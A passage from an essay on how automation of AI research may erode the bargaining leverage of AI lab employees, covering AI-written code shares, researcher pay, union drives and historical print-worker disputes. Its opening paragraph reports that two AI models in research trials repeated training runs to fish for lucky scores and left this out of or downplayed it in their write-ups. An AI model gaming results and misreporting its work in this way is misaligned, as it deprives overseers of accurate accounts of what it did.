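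Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up.

The exaggeration matters for leverage as much as the poor scores do. Each attempt used only thousands of dollars of computing, so a company whose researchers had left could afford a hundred attempts for less than one researcher's annual pay. It would need only one attempt to succeed, but it would also need someone who could identify the successful one.

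Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran its own trials of automated research, likewise found that no model produced a fundamentally new method, though newer models did clearly better at every stage. Owen and Bye described progress as exceptionally fast. Two newer models scored higher on their task, but probably because they had learned about the human method in training, and neither matched it.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in an expert workshop disagreed about whether AI's growing role in research was a sign that full automation was coming. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates a chance of about 31 percent that DeepMind will report reaching one of its thresholds for automated research before the end of 2027.

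### Why the share of AI-written code is a poor guide

AI wrote 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code, Axios reported.

AI can write 75 percent of Google's code without replacing any of its engineers, for example if they still write 100 lines a day and AI adds another 300. People at Google also still review what AI writes. An employee told 404 Media that AI had relieved the pressure on writing code but "everything else has become the bottleneck", including testing and human review. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google's cloud business, made the same point after making a very large AI-assisted code change herself.

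Code reviewers may be harder to replace than the people who used to write the code, because reviewers have to understand a system that nobody wrote by hand. But they may quickly become unnecessary if AI learns to review code reliably. The share of AI-written code would be about the same in both cases.

### The market for researchers and for everyone else

Pay is better evidence of what companies think their researchers are worth. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) says that leading companies were offering researchers up to seven figures in cash, and that Meta's packages had reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Google and Meta also let some researchers' stock vest within months, so those researchers give up much less money if they leave again.

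Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, had raised about $2 billion, yet in January 2026 OpenAI rehired three of the lab's founding team members in one week. A former OpenAI researcher thought the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and suggested that OpenAI had also seen a chance to damage a competitor's fundraising. High pay may therefore overstate how much a company needs a researcher's work, because the company is also paying to weaken a rival. It also shows researchers using their leverage to get money, which is weak evidence about whether they would use it to change policy.

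Google has lost prominent people too. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that defections were raising questions about DeepMind's ability to compete. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Google announced in August that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several top researchers were leaving to found Discovery Loop. The employees who had asked Dean for help over military work lost a possible ally. His new company aims to eventually automate machine-learning research, which could further weaken those employees' bargaining position.

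Researchers who start a company cannot take their employer's chips with them. Kahn and Goldman thought limited computing power was one reason that young AI companies struggled to keep staff. If agents do more of the research, the number of agents a company can run will matter more, and a team that leaves will lose more of its productive capacity.

Other technical staff already face a much worse job market. Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026. Economists at Stanford found that employment among the youngest American software developers fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and mid-2025. AI is probably not the only cause, because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and began cutting jobs before AI could do much of their engineering. Whatever the cause, an engineer who fears a long job search will hesitate to threaten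 to leave.

If 300 leading researchers would cost $50 million each to replace, losing them all would cost a company $15 billion, while losing 10,000 other engineers at $200,000 each would cost $2 billion. The engineers can supply far more signatures and votes, and they need a union's protection more, but they could not put much pressure on leadership without some of the researchers. The researchers can negotiate excellent terms for themselves, so they would have to join for their colleagues' sake or because they cared about what the company was building.

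### Acting before leverage declines

If researchers may soon lose their leverage, they have a strong reason to seek binding rights now, as the organisers of the DeepMind union drive are doing.

The possibility that leverage will grow before it falls is a weak reason to wait. Suppose researchers expect to have 20 percent more leverage next year unless automation eliminates it. Waiting would increase their leverage on average only if the chance of that loss was below about 17 percent. Leaders who expect their staff to become replaceable have an incentive to delay, because a year of polite negotiation does them little harm and they may have no reason to concede afterward.

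Newspaper printers faced a similar choice when computers began to replace typesetting machines. In 1974, New York's printers let publishers automate in return for guaranteed jobs for life, and the guarantees remained in force after the old machines were gone. In London in 1986, Rupert Murdoch's company dismissed more than 5,000 striking print workers and kept publishing from a new computerised plant. The New York printers made their agreement while they could still stop the newspapers from appearing. It protected their jobs but gave them no control over what the newspapers printed.

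AI employees who want to influence products would need to choose rights that do not rely on a later strike.

| Right | If a strike no longer stopped work |
|---|---|
| Bargaining over pay | The company would still have to negotiate but would have little reason to concede |
| Refusing an assignment | The company could give the assignment to an AI agent |
| Electing some directors | The directors would keep their votes while the law or company constitution provided for them |
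| Reporting a danger to a regulator | The law would still protect the employee, if any employee knew of the danger |
| Approving a release before it goes ahead | The company would still need the approval, however little work people did |

Even rights written into law can shrink with the workforce. A German company that cut its staff from 2,400 to 1,800 would generally have to give employees only a third of its supervisory board seats instead of half. Whistleblower protection would also be less useful if agents made most changes without employees watching. Employees could therefore ask for access to records of what the agents do and the right to report it.

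A rule requiring named safety staff to approve each release might preserve employees' leverage longest, because the company would still need those people after AI could do their technical work. Leaders could still appoint compliant staff or change the rule, unless an outside body, such as a regulator or an independent trust, controlled both the appointments and changes to the rule.

### How to tell whether leverage is falling

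A company could measure its dependence on staff by recording how long projects stall when researchers leave the company or take parental leave. If losing a five-person team delayed a project by four months in 2026 but by only two weeks in 2028, such a team would have much less leverage, whatever share of the code AI wrote. The amount of work done over company-wide holidays would be another indication, since agents could keep running while most people were away.

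DeepMind could publish the hours people spend on each code change alongside its 88 percent figure, and report separately on the changes that matter most to new models. Ho (2026), in "Toward an O*NET for AI R&D", proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research, named after the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation. A list of research tasks could show which still need people and how many people at each company can do them. Epoch AI could repeat its test with newly published methods and record how much human checking the results needed.

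Pay would be a useful but less reliable sign. If companies stopped matching rivals' offers to leading researchers while spending more on computing, they would probably have concluded that they needed those people less. A fall in AI companies' share prices could also reduce pay, so observers would need to compare researchers' pay with that of other staff at the same companies. For a while, companies might even make record offers to the last few indispensable researchers while laying off almost everyone else.
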